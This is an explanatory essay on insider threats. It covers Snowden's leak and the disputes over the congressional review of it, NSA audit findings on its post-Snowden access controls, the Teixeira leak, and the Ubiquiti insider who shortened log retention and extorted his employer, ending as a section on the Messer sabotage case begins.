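The blogger Marcy Wheeler wrote in emptywheel's *HPSCI* (2016) that network monitoring had not yet reached Hawaii. Congress had tried to require such monitoring in 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leaks, but the administration objected that 2013 was too soon. If Wheeler is right, Snowden may have escaped detection partly because his copying looked normal and partly because the agency was not watching closely enough.

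Snowden told his Booz Allen supervisor on 15 May 2013 that he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, and four days later he left for Hong Kong. The company began looking for him on 3 June, the first Monday after his leave ended. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published the first story based on his documents. The committee dated his first mass download to almost 11 months earlier.

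### Disputes over the committee's account

The committee called its work a review rather than an investigation because it did not want to interfere with a possible trial. Its staff did not interview Snowden, his co-workers or supervisors, or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a possible witness. They learned what the co-workers and supervisors had said from intelligence officials who had read reports of those people's interviews, so the committee received these accounts at third hand. In emptywheel's *Working Thread*, Wheeler noted that stories about Snowden's trips to Thailand and China came from an NSA lawyer's account of what co-workers had said.

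Members of both parties adopted the review unanimously, but their agreement does not make up for missing witnesses. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) took its title from Snowden's verdict.

Some of the criticism of the committee's summary is convincing. In the summary, the committee said that Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma and that he left the Army because of shin splints. Gellman, writing for The Century Foundation, gave the diploma's number and date, and said that Army records showed stress fractures in both legs. The committee also accused Snowden in the summary of doctoring his performance evaluations at the CIA. In the full review, it said only that he modified the review software "by manipulating the font", and Gellman wrote that Snowden did this to demonstrate a security hole and had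 his supervisor's permission.

These problems cast more doubt on the committee's portrait of Snowden than on its description of his methods, which relies largely on NSA forensic reports. But those reports are classified, and the NSA had an interest in how the story was told.

The committee cited the figure of 1.5 million documents with much more confidence than the evidence supports. Gellman quoted Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" every document Snowden could reach. He also quoted Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, as saying the agency could count only what Snowden touched and might have downloaded. Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer, called the number "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report One Day Before* (2016).

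Snowden said the figure seemed to come from HEARTBEAT, a system he had built. In a message quoted in Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower*, he said two levels of management had authorised the system. By this account, investigators counted files he had copied for work as stolen. This explanation is plausible, but it does not provide a more accurate total.

The dispute involves several different counts that are often confused: the documents Snowden could reach, those he copied within the network, those he carried out of the building, those he gave to journalists and those that journalists published. Logs of bulk copying are good evidence of how many he copied within the network but poor evidence of how many he carried out. According to the committee, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of the total by August 2016, which would be fewer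 than 1,500 documents.

Because of this uncertainty, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies fully assessed only a small subset. The committee thought the agencies were neglecting the rest. Wheeler suggested in emptywheel that the agencies might have had reason to believe the other documents were secure or had never left.

The timeline is also disputed. Snowden has said his breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress misleading testimony about surveillance. Kuzmarov, in *Edward Snowden, John Kiriakou and Daniel Hale Top List of Whistleblowers*, an article campaigning for pardons, reports that Snowden's 2019 memoir *Permanent Record* gives the same explanation. Kuzmarov also quotes Snowden telling a German interviewer that after seeing the testimony "there was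 no going back."

The committee replied that he had begun mass downloads on 12 July 2012, eight months before Clapper spoke. It linked the downloads to a quarrel at work instead. In June 2012, a software update that Snowden had installed crashed servers at several NSA sites. A manager sent the administrators a sarcastic email. Snowden replied to him, copying in a senior executive, and received a sharp reprimand. According to the summary, the downloads began two weeks later, although the dates in the full review give a gap of 20 days.

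Snowden says the July transfers were part of his job. If so, the date the downloads began is little evidence of when he decided to leak. Clapper's testimony may have settled his decision, but he was clearly preparing to leak before he heard it, since he had already tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras in January 2013. The evidence that the quarrel motivated him is weaker, consisting of little more than its timing.

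### Whether he raised concerns internally

In March 2014, Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns about surveillance programmes to more than ten officials. The House Intelligence Committee asked for his communications with legal, compliance and oversight staff and found nothing to support this. It found two relevant contacts. In June 2012, Snowden visited an NSA training officer after failing a course on Section 702, which covers surveillance of foreigners' communications, and complained that the course was rigged. In April 2013, he asked the agency's lawyers whether a training course was right to give executive orders the same rank as statutes. A lawyer replied that an executive order cannot override a statute, and Snowden did not write back.

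Wheeler distrusts the story about the training officer, noting in emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* that the officer wrote it down only after Snowden had publicly claimed to have contacted oversight staff. The April email is less open to doubt because the government published it, but it contains no complaint about surveillance.

The committee also says that none of his co-workers or supervisors remembered him questioning the legality or morality of US intelligence work. But the same review reports that a colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance and had no legitimate right to data on individuals' personal computers. A Hawaii colleague, by contrast, remembered Snowden having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's mission. He may well have raised concerns in conversations that left no record,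 but nobody has produced evidence of the ten reports he described.

The committee and Techdirt disagreed about whether Snowden could have complained safely. The committee argued that a 1998 law let contractors take classified concerns to Congress, and Techdirt replied that the law gave contractors no protection. The law did give contractors a way to report, but the committee concedes that it did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. The committee relied mainly on a Defense Department regulation to argue that contractors had that protection. Wheeler's article reports a claim by the policy analyst Patrick Eddington that the committee itself had blocked an attempt in 2012 to extend whistleblower protections to intelligence contractors.

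Snowden saw his June 2012 reprimand as proof that proper channels did not work. The reprimand is poor evidence of that, because the quarrel was about a software update and the manager objected mainly to his copying in an executive. Still, Snowden was a contractor who had just learned that he must never criticise a government manager, so he had some reason to expect that a complaint about surveillance would be received even worse.

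### Whether the leak served the public

The first story disclosed a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. A special surveillance court had been approving the programme in secret since 2006.

In January 2014, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the law the government relied on did not authorise the NSA's programme of collecting phone records in bulk. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The American Civil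 Liberties Union could bring that case because the leaked order showed that its phone company was handing over records. Congress voted in June 2015 to end the bulk collection. In 2020, another appeals court held in *United States v. Moalin* that the programme had been illegal and may have been unconstitutional.

This is a stronger public-interest defence than Childs's claim to be protecting his network, because independent bodies examined the programme and found it unlawful. They probably could not have done so in public without a leak. Legislators can welcome a reform and still condemn the person who prompted it, so the change in the law need not mean, as Techdirt suggests, that Congress approved of what Snowden did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath* (2016), committee members told the President in September 2016 that Snowden was "not a whistleblower"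 but "a criminal".

The defence covers only part of what he took. The committee says that the vast majority of the documents had nothing to do with privacy and dealt with military, defence and intelligence programmes. Wizner said the documents Snowden disclosed were mostly about surveillance, and called it bad faith to deny this. Both claims could be true, because the committee was describing the files Snowden took and Wizner the files he disclosed. Someone who copies files in bulk cannot know that each one exposes wrongdoing. Journalists later chose what to publish and made redactions, but by then the whole collection had left the NSA's protection.

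The extent of the harm is still unclear, partly because most of the committee's examples are redacted. The committee expected the government to spend billions of dollars repairing the damage. Gellman believes the disclosures did some harm but much more good. He gives the example of Google and other companies, which encrypted the links between their data centres after he and a colleague revealed that the NSA was breaking into those links. The encryption deprived the agency of a source of intelligence but gave the companies' customers more privacy.

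Sources also disagree about where the copies went. The House Intelligence Committee's *Snowden report highlights* state that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow. Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016) objected that the committee offered no evidence, though the relevant passages of the public version are heavily redacted. The committee also cited a Russian politician who said Snowden had shared intelligence. Snowden replied that the man was speculating.

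Snowden's motives matter less for the NSA's security than for his reputation. The agency learned of his copying only because he wanted the public to know. Wheeler argued that if a well-meaning administrator could take these files, a malicious one could have done the same, and would not have told the press.

Snowden has never stood trial. The US government charged him in June 2013 under the Espionage Act, which contains no public-interest defence, and revoked his passport. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow that month, and Russia granted him asylum in August. Croatian news site Net.hr's *Trump će otvoriti Pandorinu kutiju ako povuče ovaj potez?* reports that President Vladimir Putin granted Snowden Russian citizenship in September 2022 and that no formal pardon process has begun in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026) does not name Snowden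 among the recipients.

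## What the NSA changed after Snowden, and what auditors found

In June 2013, the month newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents, the NSA began work on reforms to prevent another such theft. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the rule was to cover all access to sensitive information by employees and contractors. In August 2013, Alexander told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent and would have machines do much of their work.

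The two-person rule conflicts with the plan to reduce staff. It needs more administrators, because two have to be available for a job that one used to do. With a smaller staff, fewer people could misuse their access, but each may control more of the network and have fewer colleagues able to check their work. Automation only partly eases the problem, since someone still has to administer it.

The agency's wider programme, Secure the Net, aimed to tighten controls on computer systems and data and to supervise staff more closely. It had 40 initiatives by June 2015, the director's deadline for finishing them all. That month, the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that 34 were complete. Congress then ordered the Defense Department's Inspector General to find out whether the agency had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited.

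### The 2016 audit

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General conducted its audit from January to July 2016 and reported the results that August in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report stayed secret until June 2017, when *The New York Times* obtained a redacted version through a lawsuit.

The auditors selected the seven initiatives they considered most important for securing the network and supervising people with privileged access. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University where the agency was a tenant. They read policies and logs, interviewed privileged users and data centre managers, and tried to get into server racks. They also tested whether the new login controls stopped staff from reaching systems they weren't approved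 to use.

| Initiative | When the NSA recorded it as complete | Auditors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new model for system administration | December 2014 | Implemented |
| Count system administrators across the agency | August 2013 | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | No date in the public version | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | No date in the public version | Partly implemented |
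| Monitor privileged users with software | No date in the public version | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | March 2014 | Not effectively implemented |

The auditors accepted two of the four initiatives with a known completion date and rejected the other two. The NSA also recorded the cut in privileged users as complete a month before it recorded finishing its count of system administrators, the most obvious group of privileged users.

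The auditors deliberately chose initiatives that presented a higher risk, and they didn't choose the sites at random. Their results are good evidence about these seven reforms but weak evidence about the other 33. The audit therefore doesn't support Techdirt's *Oversight Report Shows NSA Failed To Secure Its Systems*, which extrapolated from the results to all 40 initiatives and called the agency's efforts "only slightly more than half-baked".

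The new administration model was an improvement. It divided administrators into tiers and limited each person's privileged access to what their tasks required. For example, someone who only restarts servers might not need the power to create accounts. The auditors confirmed that the model contained these tiers and that a policy defined them. They also confirmed that the agency had assigned its administrators to the tiers and removed privileged access from some people who did not need it.

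### Two-person rooms with unlocked racks

The two-person initiative that the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined applied only to entering data centres and machine rooms. The auditors found that staff followed a consistent process for authorising entry.

In the server rooms at NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and the North Carolina laboratory, the auditors saw unlocked racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys and did not supervise people and equipment in the rooms closely enough. An unlocked rack lets someone with a legitimate reason to be there remove a disk, or connect a device to a machine that is not their responsibility. A door log showing that two people had entered would not reveal this. The second person can prevent it only by watching closely and knowing what the first is supposed to be doing.

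This control would not have stopped Snowden even if it had worked perfectly, because he collected his files over the network from a desk. To stop him, the NSA would have needed to require a second person's approval for what administrators did on their computers, such as searching other employees' drives. The NSA may have had a separate initiative for that, but the public version of the audit redacts most of its list of initiatives. The initiative left visible was narrower than the rule Nextgov described.

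Two-stage login was more relevant to Snowden's methods. It requires an administrator to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a physical token, so a colleague's password alone is not enough to log in. The colleague could still hand over the token or log in on someone else's behalf.

The NSA had begun with the administrators it considered the highest risk, but had not covered all of them. It had also left out other system and network administrators. Officials admitted that they had followed no formal process for deciding whom to include first. Such gaps let an insider looking for credentials to borrow choose a colleague who still needs only one form of proof to log in.

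### Monitoring and counting privileged users

The auditors concluded that, three years after Snowden's downloads had raised no alarm, the NSA still had not fully implemented software to monitor what privileged users did. Redactions hide almost all the details, including how many people the software covered. According to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*, the auditors told the agency to introduce automated monitoring for all administrators.

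The other two failures were in counting. Before Secure the Net, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Soon after the leak, it gave a figure to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Officials told the auditors that the figure came from a spreadsheet kept by hand, "which they no longer had".

Between July and September 2013, the NSA removed privileged access from a group of users and made them request it again by email, with a justification. The deputy chief information officer described the selection of users as arbitrary. Later, the agency removed access from some, but not all, privileged users and made them enrol again from scratch.

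This gave the NSA its first usable count of privileged users. The auditors argued that the agency should have used that count as the baseline for a reduction. Instead, the agency compared it with an earlier, unsupported figure and reported a drop. The auditors repeatedly asked for records of how many privileged users there had been before and after the purge, and how many had lost access, but the agency could not provide them. Old emails with statistics from March 2014 onwards showed the auditors that the number of privileged users had risen steadily once enrolment began.

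The audit provides no evidence that Alexander achieved the 90 percent cut in system administrators he had promised. It does not quite rule the cut out, because the figure that rose covered all privileged users, a larger group. The public version of the audit also redacts every count.

The NSA made the same mistake with data transfer agents, the staff it authorises to move data on or off a system using removable media such as USB drives. Its list of them, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials estimated how many agents there had been but acknowledged they could not substantiate the figure. In January 2014, the agency required anyone who wanted this authority to apply. By March it had received fewer applications than the estimated number of agents, so it declared the reduction complete.

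A reported cut in the number of data transfer agents proves nothing if the starting number was a guess. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 500 agents and then receives 400 applications. It can report a 20 percent cut, but if it actually started with 350, the number may have risen. At the NSA, the number of approved agents grew throughout the following year.

The deputy chief information officer replied that the agency had designed the exercise to identify and vet every data transfer agent, not to reduce their number. The vetting was worth doing, because an agency is safer when it knows who can remove data. But the initiative was called a reduction, and the NSA had recorded it as one.

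The auditors say in a footnote that one person could be both a privileged user and a data transfer agent. They mention this only to explain why the two counts might overlap, but it also matters for security because someone with both kinds of access can collect files and has permission to carry them out on a drive. Separation of duties would give these powers to different people. Without it, one person may be able to steal files alone, however few people are on either list.

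The loss of both lists made some observers suspicious. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes Marcy Wheeler's suggestion that either someone at the NSA made the records unavailable, perhaps to hide an embarrassment, or an adversary destroyed them to conceal who else had such access. She connected the second possibility with the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that began releasing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. FCW's *Watchdog* noted in 2017 that it was still unclear whether the group had obtained the tools through an insider. The audit contains no evidence of sabotage. Carelessness seems likelier to me than either of Wheeler's explanations, since organisations often lose spreadsheets they don't consider important at the time.

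### The NSA's reply

The auditors blamed the failures on the lack of a strategy. The NSA had chosen its initiatives in working groups that kept no record of their discussions, and had not decided how to measure whether each was complete. For some initiatives, officials wrote the internal report after declaring the work finished. The agency did not assess the risks to its own systems until April 2016, when most of the work was supposed to be over.

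The NSA's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, accepted all the recommendations but objected to the tone. The auditors had written that the agency was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks, and he asked them to describe its approach as tactical, reactionary or urgent instead. The auditors agreed that the approach had been tactical and reactionary but did not change the sentence. Smithberger also said that finishing everything by June 2015 had not been feasible.

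Smithberger's better point was that no set of controls can eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors agreed, but replied that the agency could still have reduced the risk further. Smithberger also called the progress "a 'good news' story" because the agency had acted quickly while continuing its intelligence work. The tiers and the new lists did improve on what existed in 2013, but speed does not explain why the agency reported reductions it could not document. Among other gaps, his plans did not extend two-stage login to every system and network administrator, and the auditors asked him to reconsider.

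After the audit became public, the NSA told FCW that it worked in one of the world's most complicated computing environments and had "never stopped seeking and implementing ways" to improve. The statement did not address the individual findings.

### Later findings, 2018 to 2025

In July 2018, the NSA's Inspector General published an unclassified version of his regular report to Congress for the first time. Five years after Alexander announced the two-person rule, the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. Nextgov reported that auditors also found missing paperwork for every system they assessed for permission to operate, and that the NSA had no authoritative inventory of its computer systems. Without an inventory, an agency cannot be sure it has found everyone with privileged access.

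Defense One (2019) reported the two-person finding again a year later. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 still listed it among the significant problems that inspection teams had found. The report also included an unresolved audit of removable media, the area in which the NSA had claimed success in March 2014. The agency said it had technical and administrative controls in place and was improving them.

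The repeated finding shows that the problem lasted, but its seriousness is unclear because the public reports do not give the number of rooms that failed or explain what was wrong with them. Inspectors visit different sites, so the agency could have fixed some rooms while inspectors found faults in others.

More recent public findings use a broader measure, the five-level scale on which federal auditors grade an agency's information security. An agency reaches level 2 by defining its policies, level 3 by applying them consistently and level 4 by measuring whether they work. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that all nine of the NSA's security areas had reached at least level 2 in 2024. An agency can reach level 2 even if its staff ignore the policies it has defined, such as a two-person rule.

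The White House budget office counts a security programme as effective only at level 4 or above. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) states that the NSA's programme was below that level on 31 May 2025. An outside accounting firm made 13 findings, which it attributed to managers who did not consistently implement and enforce security policies. The public summary does not mention two-person access and identifies older open recommendations only by number, the earliest dating from March 2011, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has fixed that problem.

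### Jack Teixeira and the night shift

Secure the Net covered the NSA but not the many other military units with access to classified networks. Jack Teixeira worked in one of them, an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard on Cape Cod. As a junior airman in technical support, he needed a top-secret clearance to help maintain classified systems, but he did not need to read the intelligence on them. From early 2022, he shared classified information with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, the month the leak became widely known. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

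In December 2023, the Air Force Inspector General reported that Teixeira was primarily responsible, but also that his unit had supervised its staff poorly. The night shift was usually three people, who mainly looked after the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones. One of them could be alone for hours. Nobody monitored what they printed, so any of them could print large numbers of classified documents undetected.

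The unit had also blurred the rule that people should see only the intelligence their work requires. Its leaders encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission. This made it harder for colleagues to challenge a technician who took an interest in classified reports.

Teixeira kept his access even though members of his unit knew of up to four occasions on which he had behaved suspiciously. In September 2022, one saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and supervisors told him to stop. The following month, they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023, a colleague saw him once again looking at material unrelated to his job.

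According to the Inspector General, a few people in the unit knew enough to report the full details to security officials but deliberately did not, partly because they feared an overreaction. He concluded that a proper report would probably have led officials to restrict Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander.

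## The Ubiquiti engineer who investigated his own theft, 2020 to 2021

In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp secretly copied confidential data from Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless network equipment whose cloud systems he administered. Unlike Teixeira's colleagues, who had failed to report what they saw, Sharp's colleagues raised the alarm, but the company put him on the team responding to the theft. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded a ransom of about $1.9 million. After the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and accused Ubiquiti of a cover-up.

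The main public record is a series of press releases from the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. The first, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2021), summarises the indictment. It calls the employer "Company-1", but Pierson (2021) named Ubiquiti in a report of the arrest. Sharp later pleaded guilty, so the details were never tested at trial.

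### What his job allowed

Sharp joined Ubiquiti in August 2018 as a senior developer, and the company paid him nearly $250,000 a year. Ubiquiti rented computing power and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and kept source code on the hosting service GitHub. Sharp had access to credentials for both and administered the company's AWS cloud. According to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*, his job also included the security of the cloud infrastructure. He could administer the cloud from home, so a two-person rule for entering server rooms, like the NSA's, would not have restricted him.

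Sharp downloaded gigabytes of data in December 2020, while interviewing for a job at another company. For most of that time he used Surfshark, a virtual private network (VPN). It passed his traffic through Surfshark's computers, so the systems he accessed recorded Surfshark's internet address instead of his.

The podcast Darknet Diaries gives a more detailed account, though it dramatises Sharp's thoughts and repeats some online rumours. According to the podcast, he logged into AWS under his own name at around 3 a.m. and found a key that opened a store of other credentials. He logged out at 3:16. Two minutes later, somebody used the key through a VPN, checked which identity it gave them, and left. Nobody reacted. On 21 December, Sharp used his own account to look through private code on GitHub. A minute after logging out, he returned through the VPN with a shared account that had full access,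 and by 5 a.m. he had copied more than 100 repositories.

The shared account helped hide him because its log entries show only that someone who knew the credentials had logged in. Like Snowden, he could take the data without changing any access rules.

### Why shortening a log weakens an access rule

Sharp also changed how long Ubiquiti kept its audit logs. An AWS service called CloudTrail recorded what people did in Ubiquiti's account, and Ubiquiti kept these records in an AWS storage area. According to the security company Wiz's entry on the incident, Sharp gave that area a lifecycle rule that automatically deleted files after one day.

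AWS's *Managing log retention*, which covers a related logging service, lists retention periods from one day to ten years, and customers can change the setting at any time. One day is therefore a standard option, and an administrator does not have to break anything to choose it.

The new setting weakened Ubiquiti's access rules by making them harder to enforce, although it did not open or alter any source code or change anyone's permissions. Software enforces most rules by refusing requests from people without permission, but Sharp's credentials were valid, so it would refuse few of his requests. He was supposed to use his credentials only for work, and Ubiquiti could enforce that rule only afterwards, by finding out what he had done. Suppose a manager reviews the logs every Monday. If the system keeps them for a month, the manager can discover a theft from the previous Tuesday. If it keeps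 them for a day, the manager sees little more than Sunday's entries and can't tell that anyone broke the rule. The log entry for the new setting also disappears after a day if it goes into the same storage area.

The first charge against Sharp was intentionally damaging a protected computer. Prosecutors said he had done this by altering "log retention policies and other files" to conceal his actions. He pleaded guilty to that charge.

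He also tried to incriminate his coworkers. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) states that he renamed session files so that other people would appear responsible for his logins. Darknet Diaries reports that he renamed 18 sessions. This was arguably worse than deleting the records and leaving a noticeable gap, because the false names could lead investigators to suspect innocent people.

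### A suspect on the response team

Darknet Diaries says that a couple of employees noticed strange activity and that Ubiquiti set up a team to deal with it. Sharp was an obvious choice for the team because few people probably knew the cloud systems as well as he did. The theft required the same knowledge, but the company had no reason yet to suspect him.

According to Darknet Diaries, he created pointless work while he was on the team, and told colleagues he had never used Surfshark when they became interested in the VPN. His position would also have let him learn what they had found and prepare his answers. In their press releases, prosecutors do not accuse him of destroying evidence during that time.

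In January 2021, senior Ubiquiti employees received an anonymous email demanding 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. Darknet Diaries reports that half was for returning the data and half for revealing a backdoor into Ubiquiti's systems, with a deadline of midnight on 9 January. After Ubiquiti refused to pay, Sharp published some of the files in a public folder on Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service. Keybase removed them at Ubiquiti's request.

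Slashdot's *Former Ubiquiti Dev Charged For Trying To Extort His Employer* (2021) adds that Ubiquiti found and removed a second backdoor and changed every employee's credentials. These steps are sensible against an outsider but much weaker against an employee, who receives new credentials along with everyone else.

On 11 January, Ubiquiti told customers that somebody had gained unauthorised access to systems hosted by an outside cloud provider. It had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' data but, SecurityWeek reported, could not rule this out. It advised customers to change their passwords.

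### How investigators identified him

Sharp's home internet connection failed briefly during the download. When it came back, his own internet address was visible for a time instead of the VPN's. Darknet Diaries says GitHub's logs contained both addresses for the same account, one belonging to the VPN and the other to a house in Portland, Oregon. Sharp had reportedly switched on a feature meant to block all traffic if the VPN disconnected, and it is unclear why this didn't work.

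Investigators also had records of Sharp's purchase of a Surfshark subscription through his PayPal account in July 2020, months before the theft. The subscription alone would have proved little, because Surfshark has many customers. The exposed IP address was stronger evidence because it tied the download to his home.

GitHub, payment companies and an internet provider held these records, so the one-day rule in AWS did not affect them. Badge and camera records would later help identify the attacker at Messer in a similar way. Darknet Diaries describes two more pieces of evidence that Sharp could not erase. Shortly after the theft, he had asked a colleague whether employees could collect the rewards Ubiquiti paid for reporting security flaws, and the colleague thought the question odd enough to save. A forensic team hired by Ubiquiti also examined Sharp's company-issued home router. It found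 that, during the theft, a laptop he had not handed over had transferred about as much data as the thief took.

FBI agents searched Sharp's home on 24 March 2021 and seized that laptop, which he had reportedly wiped. He denied the theft and said he had not used Surfshark before the company discovered the incident. When the agents showed him the purchase record, he said somebody else must have used his PayPal account.

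### The false whistleblower

Within days of the search, Sharp anonymously contacted Brian Krebs, a journalist who specialises in computer crime. He truthfully described himself as an employee who had worked on the response to the breach, but falsely claimed that an unknown hacker had gained root access to Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. Krebs published the story on 30 March. *Whistleblower* (Dissent, 2021) quoted the story's central allegation, that Ubiquiti had "massively downplayed" a catastrophic breach to protect its share price and had invented the involvement of an outside cloud provider.

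One part of the complaint had some basis, because customers could easily have read the January notice as blaming AWS, which hosted the systems, when the thief had used Ubiquiti's own credentials. Sharp also told Krebs that Ubiquiti kept no logs and so could not know whether anyone had reached customers' data, even though he had shortened the logs himself.

Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20 percent between 30 and 31 March, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, and the company lost more than $4 billion in market value. Slashdot's summary gives prices of $349 on 30 March and $290 on 1 April, a fall of 17 percent. The story was the obvious trigger. The $4 billion was a fall in the value of investors' shares, not an expense for Ubiquiti.

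A few days later the company confirmed the extortion attempt. It said the evidence pointed to someone with "intricate knowledge" of its cloud infrastructure, as The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* reported. Sharp's employment ended around 1 April, a week after the FBI search.

Krebs later acknowledged that Sharp had been his only source, in a statement quoted in a correction to The Verge's *Ubiquiti is accused of covering up a ‘catastrophic’ data breach*. Ubiquiti sued Krebs, accusing him of deliberately ignoring facts that favoured the company to attract readers and advertising revenue, according to MalwareTips. The security researcher Troy Hunt thought Krebs had been clear that his information came from inside the company, and found it hard to understand why Ubiquiti would treat a respected journalist this way.

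Sharp would have passed many of the checks a careful reporter makes. He worked at Ubiquiti, had helped with its response to the breach, and claimed to have tried the proper channels first. AppleInsider's *Ubiquiti massive data breach 'catastrophically worse' than reported, says whistleblower* repeated his account that he had gone to the company's whistleblower hotline and to European data protection authorities before approaching the press. Prosecutors confirm that he tried to get regulators in the United States and abroad to investigate. But only Ubiquiti's own records could show who had used the credentials. Snowden, by contrast, gave journalists documents that other people could examine, and courts later ruled on the programme they described.

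The case is likely to harm genuine whistleblowers. An editor who remembers it may insist on a second source, but an employee who reports wrongdoing is often the only one willing to talk. Companies accused of hiding a breach can also hint that the accuser caused it, as the accuser did in this case. The size of the harm is unknown because people who stay silent as a result are hard to count.

### His explanation and the sentence

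Police arrested Sharp on 1 December 2021 on four charges. On 2 February 2023 he admitted three of them: damaging a protected computer, wire fraud, and lying to the FBI. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) gives the combined maximum sentence as 35 years. Prosecutors dropped the fourth charge, which was sending a threat with intent to extort. Lee (2023) reported from the courtroom in *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* that the two sides agreed on a sentencing guidelines range of 97 to 121 months.

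Sharp asked for no prison time. He claimed that the scheme had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" and had made Ubiquiti's network safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this claim. On 10 May 2023 she sentenced him to six years in prison, about two years below the bottom of the agreed range, followed by three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

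Sharp may have been right that too many of Ubiquiti's credentials gave too much access, since his own theft depended on it. The rest of his conduct isn't consistent with a security drill. Security testers normally get permission first and report what they find, and they have reason to preserve the logs, which show whether anyone noticed them. Sharp shortened how long the logs were kept and made the evidence implicate his coworkers. According to Darknet Diaries, he admitted acting for financial gain when he pleaded guilty.

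### Would independent logs have stopped him?

If an outside firm, or a team Sharp could not instruct, had kept its own copy of the AWS logs, his one-day retention setting would have deleted only Ubiquiti's working copy. Investigators could have compared the renamed sessions with the originals, and an automatic alert about the new setting might have warned them before the ransom note arrived that somebody with privileged access was hiding something. Ubiquiti could also have easily disproved Sharp's claim to Krebs about missing logs and given customers a firmer answer about their data. A BTW Media commentary on the case argues that customers have little reason to trust a statement of "no evidence" of harm if an insider could have altered the evidence.

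Independent logs would not have prevented the theft, because logs only record activity and Sharp copied most of the code in one night with valid credentials. They might not have identified him quickly either. GitHub's records were already out of his reach, and for most of the download they showed a shared account connecting through a VPN. The download could be traced to his house only because his internet connection failed. A separate login for each person would have helped more, if he could not obtain a colleague's.

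The people keeping the logs would also have had to know whom to keep them from, because Sharp was on the response team and would have read whatever they passed to it. Ubiquiti could have avoided this by first listing everyone with enough access to commit the theft and keeping them off the team until they were cleared. That would probably have excluded most of its cloud experts, so the company would have needed outside investigators from the first day.

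One person could both copy the code and shorten the record of what he had done in AWS. With independent logs, shortening the record would have taken two people. One person could still have copied the code unless Ubiquiti also required somebody else's approval to use the shared account, or stopped giving a single account access to all its code.

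## Attacks by engineers at Messer, 2023, and Opexus, 2025

In November 2023, Daniel Rhyne, an engineer at the industrial gas company Messer North America, spent more than two weeks preparing to lock administrators out of the company's network. He put the attack on a timer and, like Sharp at Ubiquiti, posed as an outside hacker and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. In February 2025, the US government contractor Opexus dismissed Muneeb Akhter, an engineer, and his twin brother Sohaib on the same video call. Within minutes, Muneeb began deleting federal databases, which he could do only because Opexus had left his account open. A jury later convicted Sohaib of conspiracy.

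The main source on Rhyne is the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024), a criminal complaint in which an FBI agent set out the evidence for charging him. Prosecutors' announcements have not named his employer, but Topping (2026) reports in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* that the news site NJ.com identified it.

### Why a domain controller matters

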